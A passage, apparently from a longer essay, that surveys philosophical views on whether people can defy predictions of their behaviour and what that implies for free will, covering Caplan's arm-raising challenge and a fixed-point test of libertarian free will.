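Takács defines a free act as one that no predictor could calculate beforehand, which makes the failure of scientific determinism a necessary condition for free will. This definition implies that a woman doesn't keep a promise freely if her friends correctly expected her to keep it, which few people would accept. Takács grants that the paradox by itself does little to explain what free will is.

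Ismael puts more weight on defiance. Our power to override predictions is real and compatible with determinism, so Ismael thinks it is a good candidate for the sense in which we are free. Determinism seems threatening because it suggests that this power is an illusion. The box has the power too, but a more complex system could defy a prediction one time and follow it another, depending on its other goals.

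Syrakos would like libertarian free will to be true, but finds no support for it in the paradox. Syrakos also does not think the paradox helps *compatibilists*, who hold that we can be free even if determinism is true. Syrakos thinks that if factors beyond our control determine what we want, calling our will free goes beyond what the word means.

Ismael and Syrakos agree about what the box can do but disagree about what free will requires, and defying a prediction can't settle that disagreement. Caplan's definition of free will requires that a person could act differently with everything else the same. When you lower your arm after hearing "up" and raise it after hearing "down", not everything else is the same, because you have heard different words.

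### Caplan's arm and the continuity test

*Fixed points and free will* quotes Caplan repeating his challenge on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He says that if the physics textbook is right, someone should be able to give him an "unconditional prediction" of whether he will raise his arm in five seconds. A correct unconditional prediction may well exist. If a scientist is going to say "up" and Caplan will respond by keeping his arm down, then "his arm will stay down" is true without any condition, even though the scientist tells him something different.

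Caplan thinks probabilistic predictions are no harder to defeat than definite ones. If he hears that he has a 30% chance of raising his arm, he can decide not to raise it, which makes the probability zero. A single trial wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, since a man with a 30% chance of raising his arm keeps it down most of the time. Twenty trials would be more convincing, because if the forecast were right, he would keep his arm down in all twenty less than once in a thousand times. But if he always keeps his arm down, a forecast of 0% comes true. To defeat every forecast, he must sometimes raise his arm after hearing 0%, and the probability that he raises it must jump at some point as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%.

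*Fixed points and free will* proposes a test of libertarian free will based on this jump. It describes a rule that defeats every forecast, which is to always pick the same act if the forecast is close to even and toss a coin if it is far from even. The author thinks almost all libertarians would say that people can always defy forecasts in this way. But physics seems to allow only continuous reactions, which always have a fixed point. An experimenter could therefore reward someone for beating the forecasts and look for a probability that stays accurate however hard the person tries. The author asks what reason would be left, if one exists, for saying that the person could have chosen otherwise.

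The test can only count against free will, because even if nobody finds a fixed point, the person may still be a deterministic system, as the box shows.

A commenter doubts that Caplan would be impressed, and imagines him replying that the essay has replaced his thought experiment with a different one. Caplan's own remark about 0.3 makes that reply hard to give. He could instead say that free choices can follow regular patterns, as he accepts in the case of criminals who make a long series of brutal choices. Someone who hears "50%" might raise his arm half the time and still choose freely each time. The test is a problem for Caplan only if the person is really trying to break the pattern and can't.

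Even then, the cause might have nothing to do with his will. Bob had a fixed point only when he sometimes misread the dial, so a libertarian could fairly object that such a test measures his eyesight. Printed numbers would avoid the misreading, but they don't guarantee a fixed point.

The experimenter also can't observe a jump directly. He can measure how often the person acts after each of a limited number of forecasts, and some continuous curve will fit any such set of results. If he finds no fixed point, one may still exist where the curve is too steep for him to locate it.

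Failed predictions are weak evidence for free will, even when nobody is trying to make them fail. Sanchez (2009), replying to Caplan, points out that we will probably never be able to predict the exact second next Tuesday when the sun will come out from behind a cloud over his house, yet nobody infers that the weather has free will. He allows that we would have to consider stranger explanations if close study showed that the brain is radically unpredictable in ways other physical systems are not.

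Sealed predictions would test determinism better than announced ones, because a person can't defy a prediction she hasn't heard. If sealed predictions kept failing however well scientists measured her brain, that would be stronger evidence against determinism than her defying an announced one. To use those failures as evidence of free will, Caplan would still have to show that they came from her choices and not from chance, since he thinks random acts are no freer than determined ones.
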